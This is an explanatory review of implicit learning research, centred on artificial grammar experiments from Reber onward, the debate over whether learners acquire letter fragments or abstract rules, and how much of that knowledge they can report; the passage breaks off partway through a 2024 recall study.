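# Implicit learning and the gap between what learners can do and what they can say

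## What is implicit learning, and how is it studied?

Implicit learning is learning that shows in what people do, although they did not set out to learn and cannot readily report what they learned. The standard example is learning a first language. Wilts and Haider (2023) point out in *Concurrent visual sequence learning* that preschoolers pick up their first language by listening and cannot state its rules. Most adults are not much better at stating them. English speakers say "a big red ball" and hear that "a red big ball" is wrong, but they usually don't know what rule it breaks.

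The speaker clearly knows something, but it is much less clear what that knowledge consists of, or whether it is unconscious or just hard to put into words. Observing everyday speech can't settle this, because nobody knows exactly what a given speaker has heard over the years. Experimenters can avoid this problem by inventing a small grammar and controlling every example of it that people see, as the American psychologist Arthur Reber did in 1967.

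Reber had language in mind from the start. Linguists of the time were describing grammars that looked too complex for an infant to learn, and one response was to suppose that the essentials are inborn. Another response, according to *Implicit Learning 50 Years On*, was to study that learning in the laboratory with simplified artificial grammars. In his *Foreword* to a collection on language learning, Reber (2015) recalled that he meant the work as a counterweight to Noam Chomsky's view that grammar is innate.

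Rebuschat (2015), in *Introduction*, describes the two main experiments. In the first, Reber had one group memorize letter strings that followed a hidden grammar, such as TPTS and VXXVPS, while another group memorized random strings. The first group learned faster. In the second experiment, people again memorized grammatical strings, and Reber did not mention rules or a later test. Afterward, he told them that the strings had followed a grammar and asked them to judge whether new strings followed it too. Half of them did. People judged 79% of the new strings correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, but could not state the rules when asked.

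The groups had only five people each, according to *Does complexity matter?* (Schiff and Katan, 2014), a meta-analysis of such experiments. But the basic effect is easy to reproduce. Rebuschat remembers a classroom version at Cambridge in which students snapped their fingers for a legal string and slammed the table for an illegal one.

### A grammar with five letters

Many later studies use the grammar that Reber and Allen introduced in 1978. It is a finite-state grammar, a chart of states joined by one-way arrows, each labelled with one of five letters (M, R, T, V or X). Researchers make a string by following arrows from the start state, choosing any arrow that leads out of each state, and writing down the letters in order. The string may end only at certain states.

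| State | Letters that may come next | May the string end here? |
|---|---|---|
| Start | M (go to 1) or V (go to 2) | No |
| 1 | T (stay at 1) or V (go to 3) | No |
| 2 | X (go to 1) or X (go to 4) | No |
| 3 | R (go to 2) or T (go to 5) | Yes |
| 4 | R (stay at 4) or M (go to 5) | Yes |
| 5 | None | Yes |

MTTV is legal because M leads to state 1, each T loops back to state 1, and V leads to state 3, where the string may end. VXVRXVT is also legal. V leads to state 2, X to 1, V to 3, R back to 2, X to 1 again, V to 3 and T to 5. MXVT is illegal because M leads to state 1, where only T or V can follow. The only illegal pair is MX, since XV and VT both occur in legal strings.

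Each letter labels two of the ten arrows, so a letter alone does not identify a position in the chart. The grammar is still very restrictive. Five letters can form 19,500 strings of three to six letters, but only 41 are legal. Redington and Chater (1996), in *Transfer in Artificial Grammar Learning*, reprint the standard lists, which have 20 legal strings for study, then 25 legal and 25 illegal strings for the test. Five of the legal test strings also appear on the study list, but most of the test strings are new.

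Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, followed a typical procedure with French psychology students. In the standard condition, students studied a booklet of legal strings for ten minutes. They then went through a second booklet of legal and illegal strings, at one string every five seconds, and crossed out those they felt were ungrammatical. In the usual version of the task, the experimenter presents the study phase as a memory exercise, so the test comes as a surprise. An interview or questionnaire about the rules follows.

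Reber's 79% is higher than most results. Schiff and Katan's tables list scores between 55% and 75% correct for most experiments, and slightly below 50% for a few. Three entries for the 1978 grammar are 53%, 55% and 62%.

With scores that low, the baseline matters. Researchers have mostly compared participants' scores with the 50% expected from guessing, but people who never saw the study strings sometimes beat 50% too. Redington and Chater cite untrained groups at 56% and 57%, and one observation as high as 60%, though other untrained groups did not differ from chance. Don Dulany, who ran the experiment with the 56% group, suspected that familiar items helped, such as MTV, which is a legal string and also the name of a television channel. Untrained people may also learn during the test by noticing which strings look odd beside the others. A score of 60% from a trained group is therefore weaker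 evidence of learning unless an untrained group took the same test and did worse.

### Reber's three claims

Reber drew three conclusions from this work, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that the learning is unintended. People try to memorize strings without being told about any rules until the study phase is over, yet they still learn something that helps them judge strings they have not seen. This claim is the least disputed. In *Implicit Learning*, a review of the field, Perruchet (2008) finds that virtually every definition includes the absence of an intention to learn.

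Reber also held that the knowledge is abstract, meaning that people acquire the structure of the grammar independently of the letters that carry it. This is a stronger claim than saying that people abstract at all. Redington and Chater point out that reading a mark as the letter M, instead of as a pattern of light and dark, is already a kind of abstraction, as is picking up, across many strings, that certain letters tend to occur together. Neither of these is in dispute, but Reber's stronger claim is. Perruchet and Pacteau argued that knowledge of bigrams, meaning pairs of adjacent letters, is enough to explain most of the performance. Reber came to regret some of his vocabulary, writing in the *Foreword* that the term "rule" had caused him trouble for decades and that he had always thought of the core process as detecting which elements vary together.

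The remaining claim is that the knowledge is unconscious. Reber chose "implicit" as a euphemism for "unconscious" that would not remind anyone of psychoanalysis. The early evidence for this claim was that people could not state the rules, but that is evidence of unconscious knowledge only if they had learned abstract rules. Suppose a participant rejects MXVT because she never saw MX in the study list. She has no rules to report, so her failure to report any doesn't show whether the knowledge she did use was conscious. Perruchet and Pacteau raised this objection, and learners do report more than the earliest interviews suggested.

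One of the three claims can be true when the others are false. For example, someone could learn letter pairs without meaning to but be fully conscious of them, which would make the first claim true and the other two false.

### Sequences and categories

Other tasks share the design of the grammar experiments. *Implicit learning* (Cleeremans, Destrebecqz and Boyer, 1998) divides this design into three parts: exposure to some hidden structure, a measure of performance, and a measure of what people consciously know.

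In the serial reaction time task, people press a key to match the position of a target on a screen, and the positions follow a hidden sequence. People shown the sequence become faster than people shown random positions, but often cannot describe the pattern.

In category-learning tasks, people sort items into groups and find out after each guess whether they were right. The items might be lines that differ in length and tilt. A rule-based category has a rule that is easy to state, such as "the lines are long", while an information-integration category requires people to combine length and tilt in a way that is hard to state.

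### Four meanings of "implicit"

When researchers call learning implicit, they may mean that the learner did not intend to learn, is unaware of the knowledge, cannot control its use, or cannot put it into words. These features often occur together in the laboratory, which makes it easy to treat them as one property, but in everyday cases some occur without the others.

People who hear an advertising jingle often enough learn it without intending to. The lack of intention is the only implicit part of this learning, because they know that they know the jingle and can choose whether to recite it. Typing is closer to the reverse. People practice it on purpose, but Wilts and Haider note that students can type fluently without explicitly knowing where each letter is. Cleeremans and colleagues describe a similar laboratory task, in which people run a simulated sugar factory and try to hold output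 at a target by changing the number of workers. They want to master the system and typically do so fairly well, but they cannot describe precisely how it works.

People can also control how they use knowledge that they cannot put into words. An adult imitating a toddler can start and stop producing ungrammatical sentences at will, without being able to name any of the rules those sentences break.

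Awareness is hard to separate from verbal report because the obvious way to find out what people are aware of is to ask them. Yet most people who can confidently recognize a friend's voice on the telephone would struggle to describe it. Reber makes a related point about grammar. Speakers can be quite sure that a sentence is wrong without being aware of the rule it violates. They are aware of having knowledge but unaware of its content. "No awareness" is therefore ambiguous unless we specify whether people are unaware of having the knowledge or unaware of its content.

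Being unable to control knowledge is also different from not using it on purpose. Perruchet illustrates this with an experiment that he and Annie Vinter published in 2000. Adults who draw a circle tend to go clockwise if they begin in the lower half and counterclockwise if they begin in the upper half. Vinter and Perruchet guided people through drawings that reversed this pattern, and their free drawing changed for a long time afterward. Some participants may well have noticed the reversal, but that would have given them no reason to draw differently later, so deliberate use of the knowledge poorly explains the change. Perruchet considers this kind of unintentional influence much better established than learning without awareness.

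Whether learning is intentional depends on what people learn. Perruchet and Pacteau told some students to look for the rules and steered others away from them, the usual contrast between intentional and incidental learning. But if both groups learned letter pairs, even the students looking for rules learned them incidentally.

Perruchet concludes that implicit learning needs at least some attention to the material, although early work sometimes suggested otherwise. He reports that people who had to generate random numbers while studying the strings judged grammaticality less accurately afterward.

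### Competing definitions

Definitions of implicit learning combine these properties in different ways. Cleeremans and colleagues mention a review by Frensch that lists eleven definitions. According to Rebuschat, Reber originally used the term for learning in which people neither intend to learn nor become aware of what they have learned. Cleeremans and colleagues prefer a more neutral definition, in which people learn without intending to and the resulting knowledge is "difficult to express". *Influence of Emotions on Elementary-School Children’s Implicit Learning* quotes Seger's definition, "a non-episodic and an unintentional learning of complex information", which does not mention awareness. ("Non-episodic" means that the result is not a memory of particular events.) A typical characterization given in *Selecting for Learning Potential* is more demanding, requiring the learning to be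 automatic, associative, nonconscious and unintentional.

Suppose a participant memorizes strings without thinking about rules and then judges 65% of new ones correctly. She cannot explain her judgments, but she can recognize letter pairs from the strings she studied. Because she did not intend to learn the grammar and finds her knowledge hard to express, her learning meets the neutral definition and probably Seger's. It meets Reber's only if recognizing the pairs does not count as being aware of what she learned. Two researchers could therefore agree on what she did but disagree about whether it involved implicit learning.

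The definitions also differ in what they call implicit. Cleeremans and colleagues note that the word can apply to acquiring knowledge, to the knowledge itself, or to retrieving it. Most experiments test the knowledge, often some minutes after the learning, so their results do not necessarily apply to how it was acquired. Jiménez (1997), in *Implicit Learning*, argues that researchers must assume a specific relation between the intention to learn and whether the resulting knowledge is conscious before they can use the definition in an experiment.

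Perruchet raises a more basic difficulty. If the definition of implicit learning includes unawareness, the field's main task is to find out whether implicit learning exists, and in his judgment no experimental procedure yet meets that definition in a way that others can reliably reproduce. Defining it only by the lack of intention makes its existence easy to prove, but the term then means little more than incidental learning and leaves out the puzzle of the speaker who cannot state her grammar.

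An intermediate definition is safer for comparing experiments. Under this definition, learning is implicit if it shows in performance although the learner did not intend to learn and cannot, or seemingly cannot, report what she learned. Researchers can then measure her articulable knowledge, which is what she can put into words when asked, and any awareness beyond it.

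## What do people learn from an artificial grammar?

*Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994) reviews the evidence and concludes that participants often learn the strings they studied, or pieces of them, rather than the rules of the grammar. These participants have no rules to report, so asking them for rules would violate the paper's information criterion, which requires an awareness test to measure the knowledge that actually drives performance. Researchers therefore have to find out what participants know about a grammar before they can test whether that knowledge is conscious.

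### Rules, whole strings or fragments

Reber thought that people learn rules, working out the structure of the grammar while they study and checking new strings against it at the test. Kinder and Assmann (2000), in *Learning artificial grammars*, point out that this makes each judgment all-or-none, since a person either knows whether a string is legal or guesses. Someone who scores 60% would know the answer for 20% of the strings and guess right on half of the rest.

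The psychologist Lee Brooks proposed in 1978 that people store whole strings while they study, without abstracting anything from them, and later accept a new string if it looks like one they remember. For example, someone who remembers MTTVT would accept MTTV because only the last letter is missing. This strategy works without any knowledge of the grammar because legal strings usually look more like the study strings than illegal ones do.

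A preference for legal strings could just be a preference for familiar-looking ones. In 1992 John Vokey and Brooks designed a test to separate these explanations. Some of their test strings differed by one letter from a study string, others differed by at least two letters from every study string, and both sets included legal and illegal strings. Perruchet's 2008 review reports that people accepted similar strings more often than dissimilar ones of the same legal status. But they also preferred legal strings when similarity was equal, which resemblance to a single study string cannot explain. Vokey and Brooks suggested that people may also compare a new string with the whole study set at once.

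Fragments offer a simpler explanation of both results. If people remember groups of two or three letters, they will favor strings that share many of these groups with the study list. Perruchet (1994) argued that similar strings share more groups with the list than dissimilar strings do, and legal strings more than illegal ones, so neither memory for whole strings nor a grammar is needed to explain the results. Vokey and Brooks (1994), in *Fragmentary knowledge and the processing-specific control of structural sensitivity*, replied that anyone who holds a purely literal account would have to reject the experiments in which people succeed with letters they never studied. Memory for particular strings probably plays some part. Perruchet accepts in his review that it explains some of the variation in people's judgments, but reports a consensus that it cannot explain all of it.

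### Scoring strings by their letter pairs

Scoring a few strings shows how fragments could be used in place of a grammar. Perruchet and Pacteau converted the standard study strings into a list of 51 bigrams, keeping the proportion of each bigram about the same. For example, XV makes up 6 of the 82 adjacent pairs in the strings, so it appears 4 times in the list. The table uses the counts from that list.

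| String | Legal? | Count of each bigram | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTTV | Yes | MT 3, TT 3, TV 5 | 3.67 |
| MXVT | No | MX 0, XV 4, VT 3 | 2.33 |
| VRRRM | No | VR 6, RR 4, RR 4, RM 1 | 3.75 |

A learner can accept MTTV and reject MXVT without knowing anything about states and arrows. She will do so if she accepts any string with an average above 3, or if she rejects any string containing a pair she has never seen.

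Both would wrongly accept VRRRM because all of its pairs are familiar. The string breaks the grammar because an opening V leads to state 2, where only X can follow. But someone who knew every allowed pair and first letter would misjudge only this string on the standard test list, so the test can hardly distinguish a person who has learned the grammar from one who has learned pairs.

### Does knowledge of pairs explain the judgments?

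Perruchet and Pacteau ran three experiments with 264 students. In Experiment 1, 59 of the 89 students studied 20 whole strings, and about half of these 59 were told to look for rules. The other 30 studied only a list of 51 bigrams (letter pairs), so they could not learn any larger structure. All 89 then judged the same 50 strings twice.

The students who studied whole strings were right 63.3% of the time if they had not been told to look for rules and 60.2% if they had. Those who studied bigrams (pairs of letters) scored significantly lower, at 57.2%. But 16 of the 100 judgments involved strings with an illegal first letter, and a list of bigrams doesn't show which letters can come first. On the other 84 judgments, the string learners scored 59.3% and the bigram learners 61.0%, which was not a significant difference.

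This shows that pairs are enough to reach the usual score, but not that the string learners relied on them. Before the test, Perruchet and Pacteau told the bigram learners that legal strings contained only pairs from their list, so these students knew how to use what they had learned. The string learners got no such hint and could have reached a similar score in another way.

Experiment 2 was a harder test of what the string learners knew. In it, 56 students studied legal strings and 61 studied strings with the letters rearranged more or less at random. The test had 24 legal strings, 24 strings such as MXVT, which contain a letter pair that the grammar never produces, and 24 strings such as VRXV, which contain a permissible pair in the wrong place. Someone who knows the grammar should reject VRXV as readily as MXVT.

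Perruchet and Pacteau scored people by the percentage of illegal strings they rejected minus the percentage of legal strings they rejected by mistake. They used this score instead of the percentage correct because illegal strings outnumbered legal ones. A score of zero means no ability to tell the two apart. Students who had studied legal strings scored 19.6 for impossible pairs but only 7.0 for misplaced ones, which would correspond to about 60% and 53.5% correct on a balanced test. The control students scored close to zero on both.

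The students had still learned something about position, since their score of 7.0 was reliably better than the controls'. Most of this knowledge seems to have concerned how strings begin. They scored 14.0 when the misplaced pair came first and 5.5 when it came later. Perruchet and Pacteau call this comparison only suggestive, because the pairs in different places also differed in their letters and in the length of the string.

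In Experiment 3, another 58 students studied the strings and then rated each of the 25 possible letter pairs from 1 (sure it was absent) to 6 (sure it was present). Pairs from the strings averaged 4.4 and the others 3.3. Students gave higher ratings to pairs that had occurred more often, with a correlation of .61. Only three pairs from the strings, RM, XM and XT, scored below the best-rated of the others, and these had occurred one, two and four times.

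Perruchet and Pacteau then used each student's ratings to simulate grammaticality judgments. The simulation rejected a string if it contained any pair the student had not recognized. On the test from Experiment 1, without the first-letter items, the simulated score was 18.9 and the students' actual score was 17.2. On the test from Experiment 2, without the misplaced pairs, the simulated score was 18.5 and the actual score was 19.6.

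Reber objected that Perruchet and Pacteau had chosen the cutoff for "recognized" to make the simulation fit. A pair rated 1 or 2 always counted as unrecognized. A pair rated 3 did too if the student's simulation would otherwise have rejected fewer than a quarter of the strings. In *Implicit Acquisition of Abstract Knowledge About Artificial Grammar* (1991), Perruchet and Pacteau answered that they had adjusted the cutoff to match how many strings people rejected, not how accurately they judged. That is reasonable, but the simulation has another limitation. Different students rated the pairs and judged the strings, so the simulation could match only group averages, and it doesn't show that anyone rejected a particular string because of a particular pair. Dulany and two colleagues had come closer to showing this in 1984, when they asked people to mark the letters that made each string legal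 or illegal.

### The anagram experiment

A 1977 experiment by Reber and Lewis seemed to rule out an explanation based on letter pairs. They gave people 15 of the 43 strings that a grammar could produce, then asked them to rearrange scrambled letters into legal strings. Some pairs were rarer in the 15 study strings than in the full set of 43. People who relied on remembered pairs should reproduce the pair frequencies of the study strings, while people who had learned the grammar should come closer to those of the full set. The pair frequencies in the solutions correlated .04 with those in the study strings and .72 with those in the full set.

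Perruchet, Gallego and Pacteau (1992), in *A Reinterpretation of Some Earlier Evidence for Abstractiveness of Implicitly Acquired Knowledge*, argued that the task produced this pattern. The anagrams were the 28 remaining strings, scrambled. People could write VV only if an anagram contained two Vs, so the available letters pushed them toward the pairs in those 28 strings. Pair frequencies in the 28 strings correlate .95 with those in the full set, which is mostly made up of the same strings, but only .23 with those in the study strings. Pair frequencies also varied much less in the study strings than in the full set, which makes a high correlation with the study strings harder to obtain.

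To test this, they gave 26 students the original 15 strings and 27 students only the pairs from those strings. The pair learners solved 2% of the anagrams, compared with 11% for the string learners and 1.3% expected by chance. But in both groups, the pairs in their attempts correlated more strongly with the full set than with the study strings (.73 and .46 for the pair learners, .55 and .18 for the string learners). So people who had never seen a whole string showed the same pattern that Reber had taken as a sign of deep, abstract knowledge.

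Reber and Lewis's participants had trained for longer and solved 46% of their anagrams, so they might have abstracted the grammar at a later stage. But this correlation could not reveal it, because the more anagrams people solve, the closer their correlation with the full set gets to .95, however they solve them. Perruchet and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence removes an argument for abstraction but does not show that none took place. The string learners clearly knew more than pairs, because they solved five times as many anagrams. They may have known which letters can begin and end a string.

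### The same grammar with new letters

Transfer experiments, which Reber began in 1969, provide better evidence for abstraction. People study strings written in one set of letters, then judge strings written in another. If C replaces M, P replaces T and D replaces V, then MTTV becomes CPPD. Remembering MT or TV doesn't help people judge CPPD, which contains neither. In several experiments people still did better than chance, although usually worse than with the original letters.

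In their 1991 reply, Perruchet and Pacteau accepted that people must abstract something to do this, but questioned whether it happens during study. A participant judging DJDMJJ might recall CVCPVV and SCPTVV from the study list, notice that both end in a double letter, and accept the new string because it does too. She would be abstracting during the test, probably on purpose, just after the experimenter has told her that rules exist.

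Some results support this explanation. In a 1989 study by Mathews and colleagues, people whose letters were changed beat chance only after some trials with feedback. Perruchet's review also cites a 1997 experiment by Gomez in which only people with enough explicit knowledge of the rules transferred it.

Deliberate reasoning cannot explain transfer in infants, though. Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-olds three-syllable sentences such as "gatiti" and "linana", then sentences made of new syllables. The infants listened longer to sentences like "wofewo", which broke the pattern, than to ones like "wofefe", which kept it.

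Infants could recognize the same pattern in new syllables by noticing repetition. In both "gatiti" and "wofefe", the second syllable differs from the first and the third repeats it. Perruchet's review argues that adults in the more complex grammar experiments need nothing more sophisticated. MTTV and CPPD both have a double letter in the middle, and a person who has noticed doubles in that position can recognize them in any set of letters. Redington and Chater reached a compatible conclusion with simple computer models, which transferred what they had learned by storing two- and three-letter fragments and finding analogies between them and the new strings.

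The drop in accuracy is also a problem for Reber's account, because rules that don't depend on particular letters should work equally well with new ones. Some drop would be understandable if people first have to work out which new letter replaces which old one. But transfer shows only that people can detect patterns of repetition across different letters, which is much less than knowing the grammar.

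### Tests that hold fragments equal

Another way to test whether people learn rules is to make fragments useless for telling legal strings from illegal ones. Knowlton and Squire (1996) matched legal and illegal test strings on chunk strength, a measure of how often their two- and three-letter fragments had occurred during study. People still preferred the legal strings. Knowlton and Squire concluded that people learn both fragments and abstract rules.

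Kinder and Assmann repeated the experiment with 20 students and found the same preference. They then used regression to test whether other features of the strings, including the first letter, the pattern of repetitions and the presence of particular letters, could explain it. Once they included single letters, legality no longer significantly predicted the judgments. But its estimated effect shrank only from .119 to .102, so this analysis alone is weak evidence against rule learning.

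Their second experiment is more of a problem for Reber. Another 20 students studied 125 different strings, each shown twice, which should have given them an excellent chance to learn the rules. But they then accepted illegal strings more often than legal ones, which someone who had learned the grammar would have no reason to do.

Kinder and Assmann traced part of this reversal to rare letters. F had occurred 73 times during study, compared with 210 times for V, and the legal test strings happened to contain more Fs and Xs than the illegal ones. Students tended to reject strings with these letters. Taking letters into account halved the reversal, so the rest must have come from some other feature or from chance. An earlier study by Meulemans and Van der Linden had used almost the same strings without finding a reversal, and a replication would be useful.

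The students' confidence ratings were also evidence against all-or-none knowledge. If people either know that a string is legal or guess, accepting strings they are less sure of should add legal and illegal ones in a fixed proportion, so plotting the share of legal strings accepted against the share of illegal ones would give a straight line. If people instead judge how familiar each string feels, the plot should curve, and the ratings in both experiments were consistent with a curve. This is evidence against Reber's version of rule learning, but a model with many small rules of different strengths could also produce graded judgments.

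### How models judge strings without rules

A simple recurrent network reads a string one letter at a time and learns to predict the next letter from the current one and a copy of its own previous internal state, which carries information about earlier letters. After each prediction, a learning procedure adjusts the network's connections to reduce the error. Because all the strings use the same connections, the network retains patterns that recur in many strings better than details peculiar to one. At the test, it accepts a string if the letters fit its predictions.

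Such a network can also reproduce the reversal. Kinder and Assmann trained it on the strings from both of their experiments and varied the learning rate, which sets how much each error changes the connections. At low rates the network mostly learned how common each letter was, and at higher rates it became more sensitive to larger fragments. Over a range of learning rates, the same settings produced a preference for legal strings with the first set of materials and for illegal strings with the second. Kinder and Assmann found this range after seeing the students' results, so they were explaining the reversal rather than predicting it.

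Chunking models store fragments of the strings they have seen. In Servan-Schreiber and Anderson's competitive chunking model (1990), letters combine into small chunks and small chunks into larger ones. A new string is more familiar if it contains many stored chunks, especially large ones, and the model is more likely to accept familiar strings.

How a learner divides the strings affects how useful the chunks are. In *The formation of structurally relevant units in artificial grammar learning*, Perruchet, Vinter and colleagues (2002) illustrate this with SVDRT and HFVDX, two legal strings from another grammar. A learner who divides them into SV, DRT, HFV and DX can recombine the chunks into the legal strings SVDX and HFVDRT. A learner who divides them into SVD, RT, HF and VDX can instead form HFRT and SVDVDX, which are illegal.

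To test whether people improve at this, 78 students divided 36 strings into natural groups of letters before and after working with the strings for ten minutes. The total number of groups stayed at about 91, but the number of different groups fell from 38.5 to 35.5, which means the students were reusing the same groups more often. The improvement was about the same whether they had memorized the strings, matched them or looked for rules.

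Perruchet and colleagues reproduced this with a chunking model called PARSER. It reads a small, random number of letters at a time and stores each group as a unit. A unit fades unless it soon occurs again, while repeated units grow stronger and influence how the model divides later strings. The number of different units fell from 32.3 to 25.6, a greater improvement than the students made. The simulation supports this account of how useful fragments form, but the researchers did not test whether PARSER's units lead to humanlike grammaticality judgments.

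The two approaches imply different things about what people might be able to report. *Two ways of learning associations* (Boucher and Dienes, 2003) contrasts the separate chunks of a competitive chunking model with the distributed representations of a recurrent network. A person might recall and name a chunk such as TTV because it is a distinct item. In a recurrent network, the same regularity is spread over many connections that also encode other regularities. Both models can learn to favor legal strings, so we cannot tell from good judgments alone which kind of knowledge a person has.

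### How far are rules needed?

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a rule. Mathews would count "a legal string may begin with CVC" as abstract, because it applies to many strings. Perruchet and Pacteau replied that such knowledge need not come from a process of abstraction if people read the strings in small pieces from the start.

No experiment can completely rule out Reber's stronger claim about the grammar's structure, because researchers can never be sure they have controlled every other clue. Rules also create other patterns that are easy to miss. In a 1990 study, McGeorge and Burton showed people four-digit numbers that all contained a 3. People later favored new numbers with a 3 but could not say what the numbers had in common, as if they had learned the rule unconsciously. Wright and Burton later noticed that numbers that must contain a 3 have fewer repeated digits on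 average. At least some participants had done well partly by rejecting numbers with repeats.

Perruchet points out in a review that everyone agrees people learn statistical regularities, so the burden of proof is on those who claim that people also learn rules without trying. Results from the standard grammar test give little reason to think they do. Knowledge of fragments and first letters, along with some memory for whole strings, can explain most of what people do, and sensitivity to repetition helps explain transfer. People can learn rules when they set out to find them, but a participant who fails to describe the grammar after an ordinary experiment probably never learned it. A fairer test is whether she can report that MX never occurred or that every string began with M or V.

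## How much of their grammar knowledge can learners report?

Learners can often say which letters go together and how a string may begin. When asked for an open-ended explanation, they leave out knowledge that they reveal when a researcher shows them a string and asks about it.

### Explanations in people's own words

In the 1978 experiment that introduced the five-letter grammar, Reber and Allen asked people to justify their grammaticality judgments as they made them, and to describe afterward how they had learned. According to Shanks and St. John's summary, people gave a reason for 821 of 2,000 judgments (41%). Most commonly, they said that a string contained a forbidden pair of letters or that its pairs were allowed. 30% of all the reasons concerned the first pair in the string. People also mentioned single letters (especially the first or last), longer groups of letters, and whole strings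 that they recognized or found similar.

These reasons closely match the fragments and first letters that people seem to learn. They also changed with the training. Reber and Allen had people either look at the strings without a task or learn to pair each string with the name of a city. Pairing requires telling the strings apart, so it should improve memory for whole strings. People justified 77 judgments by saying they recognized the string after pairing, compared with 40 after just looking. This suggests that the reasons reflected what people knew, at least in part. However, their judgments were less accurate after pairing (72.4% correct) than after looking (81.2%).

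People gave no reason for the other 1,179 judgments, but these can't all have been random guesses. If every judgment with a reason was right and people guessed on the rest, they would have scored about 70.5% overall. They actually scored between 72.4% and 81.2%.

So learners knew something they didn't mention, but they may still have been conscious of it. Shanks and St. John point out that people may take an open question as a request for rules and leave out the fragments they remember. Some may have had a faint hunch about a pair and not thought it worth mentioning.

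Reber could accept that some of the knowledge was conscious. *A critical reappraisal of the evidence for unconscious abstraction of deterministic rules* (Perruchet, Gallego and Savy, 1990) describes a general model in which conscious and unconscious learning both contribute to a single body of rules. It would be a bigger problem for Reber if the conscious knowledge were enough to explain the judgments.

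### Marking the letters that decide a judgment

Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1984), in *A case of syntactical learning and judgment*, tested this with 50 undergraduates. The students studied strings from a finite-state grammar, either one at a time or all at once, and with instructions meant to encourage either implicit or explicit learning. They then judged new strings and marked the part of each that made it legal or illegal. Fifteen untrained students also judged the new strings.

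Each mark amounts to a small rule that can be checked against other strings. If a participant accepts VXVRXVT and marks XV, her rule is that XV makes a string legal. Of the examples used earlier, MTTV and VXVRXVT are legal, while MXVT, VRXV and VRRRM are illegal. Three of these five strings contain XV, but only VXVRXVT is legal, so her rule is correct for one of the three. A rule that MX makes a string illegal applies only to MXVT, which it correctly classifies.

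Each rule the students reported covered a limited range of strings, and many were imperfect guides to the grammar. But together the rules predicted the students' judgments "without significant residual", meaning that Dulany and colleagues found no reliable sign of further knowledge after accounting for the reported rules.

Dulany and colleagues called these personal sets of rules "correlated grammars". According to Dienes and Altmann, what someone has learned is positively correlated with the experimenter's grammar if using it to classify strings gives answers that correlate with the correct ones. Such rules also apply to new strings, since MX can appear in a new string as easily as in an old one. Dulany and colleagues concluded that these conscious rules explain the judgments better than an unconscious representation of the grammar.

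With 50 learners, the study could have missed a small amount of unreported knowledge. Reber, Allen and Regan made a more basic objection in 1985, that unconscious knowledge could influence the marks as well as the judgments. Suppose a participant vaguely feels that MXVT is wrong. She still has to mark something, and if MX looks slightly odd, she may mark it without being able to say why. The researchers would then credit her with a conscious rule she never had.

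Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1985), in *On Consciousness in Syntactic Learning and Judgment*, rejected the criticism and defended assessing awareness at the moment of judgment instead of through recall. They had a point about recall, since a participant might notice MX, reject the string because of it, and forget the pair before an interviewer asks about it half an hour later. But assessing awareness at the moment of judgment doesn't show whether a mark expresses a belief or a guess. A confidence rating for each mark would have helped separate the two.

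### Instructions for a partner

Mathews and colleagues found a way around this problem in 1989. They periodically interrupted learners during training and asked them to tell an imaginary partner how to recognize legal strings. People who had never studied the strings then used these instructions to take the grammaticality test.

This is a strong test of whether learners can put their knowledge into words, because the partners have no unconscious knowledge of the grammar to influence their answers. If they do better than untrained people without instructions, the improvement must come from what the learners said. The researchers also don't have to decide which statements count as rules, because any useful hint, such as "look for XV near the start", can improve the partner's score.

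The partners did worse than the learners, so the instructions left out something useful. According to Shanks and St. John, learners mostly told their partners about legal pairs and other short sequences, sometimes adding where in the string they occurred. Perruchet and Pacteau argued that the learners had acquired essentially this kind of knowledge. On that view, the instructions conveyed only part of what the learners knew, but it was the right kind of knowledge.

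Shanks and St. John don't take the partners' lower scores as evidence that the missing knowledge was unconscious. The learners had to recall everything without cues, and people usually recall less than they can recognize. Some knowledge is hard to pass on even when people are aware of it. A learner may realize that XV is much more common than RM but not think to mention it, and her partner would then treat the two pairs as equally good signs of a legal string. Partners can also misunderstand an instruction or apply it badly.

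The test is therefore more informative when partners succeed. If the partners had matched the learners, that would have been strong evidence that the learners could put their useful knowledge into words. The partners' lower scores show only that the learners didn't put all of it into their instructions. This may also partly explain why the results differ so much from those of Dulany and colleagues, whose participants had each string in front of them and could point to the letters.

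### Questions about the next letter

A 1991 experiment by Zoltan Dienes and colleagues allows a more direct comparison of open and cued questions. After training and a grammaticality test, people saw the beginnings of strings and judged which of the five letters could come next. Some items gave no letters, so people judged which letters could start a string. Others gave several, such as VXT, which only T or V can follow in the standard grammar.

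Shanks and St. John report that people's answers on the letter test correlated with their grammaticality judgments and could be used to model them. People also knew more than a list of pairs, because they were sensitive to legal pairs in illegal orders, even in the middle of a string. Their free reports also correlated with their judgments but revealed less knowledge than the letter test. Shanks and St. John infer that both tests draw on the same knowledge and that free report is less sensitive to it.

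The letter test was even more sensitive than the grammaticality test in a signal detection analysis, which measures how well people distinguish legal from illegal items separately from their general tendency to say yes. If the letter test measures conscious knowledge, these participants' grammaticality judgments revealed no additional unconscious knowledge.

Reber's objection also applies here, since someone could choose T after VXT because it feels right. Shanks and St. John think this is unlikely to matter much, because people had no time pressure and the question seems to call for conscious reflection. But they concede that the assumption that only conscious knowledge affects such a test is very strong and possibly wrong.

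Learners can deliberately choose T in the letter test without stating anything about the grammar, so the test may overestimate how much they can put into words. Free report probably underestimates it because people forget things or leave them out. With enough time and good questions, learners could probably report an amount between the two estimates.

### Comparing deliberate tests with speed and recall

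Researchers often assume that learning shows up in people's performance before they can report it. If so, a test that never mentions the grammar should detect knowledge that direct questions miss. Two sets of experiments from 2024 compared such indirect tests with tests that required people to think about what they had learned.

Jenkins, de Graaf and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing serial recall as a measure of artificial grammar learning*, showed people 64 legal sequences of abstract shapes in about five minutes, without telling them that there was a pattern. In four rounds of recall, the first before this exposure, people saw new sequences of five shapes and tried to reproduce each one by clicking on the shapes in order. If they had learned which shapes tend to go together, legal sequences should have been easier to remember. Afterward, they judged whether sequences followed the pattern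 and filled in missing shapes.

| Measure | In the laboratory (22 people) | Online (43 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | No advantage for legal sequences | No advantage for legal sequences |
| Grammaticality judgments, two rounds (chance 50%) | 59% and 65% | 55% and 58% |
| Filling in the missing shape (chance 20%) | Above chance | Above chance |

Recall of legal sequences improved more than recall of illegal ones in three of the four analyses, but this doesn't show that people learned the grammar, because the difference came from the first round, before there was anything to learn from. Legal sequences repeated shapes more often, and people were reluctant to click on the same shape twice until they had seen enough sequences with repeats.

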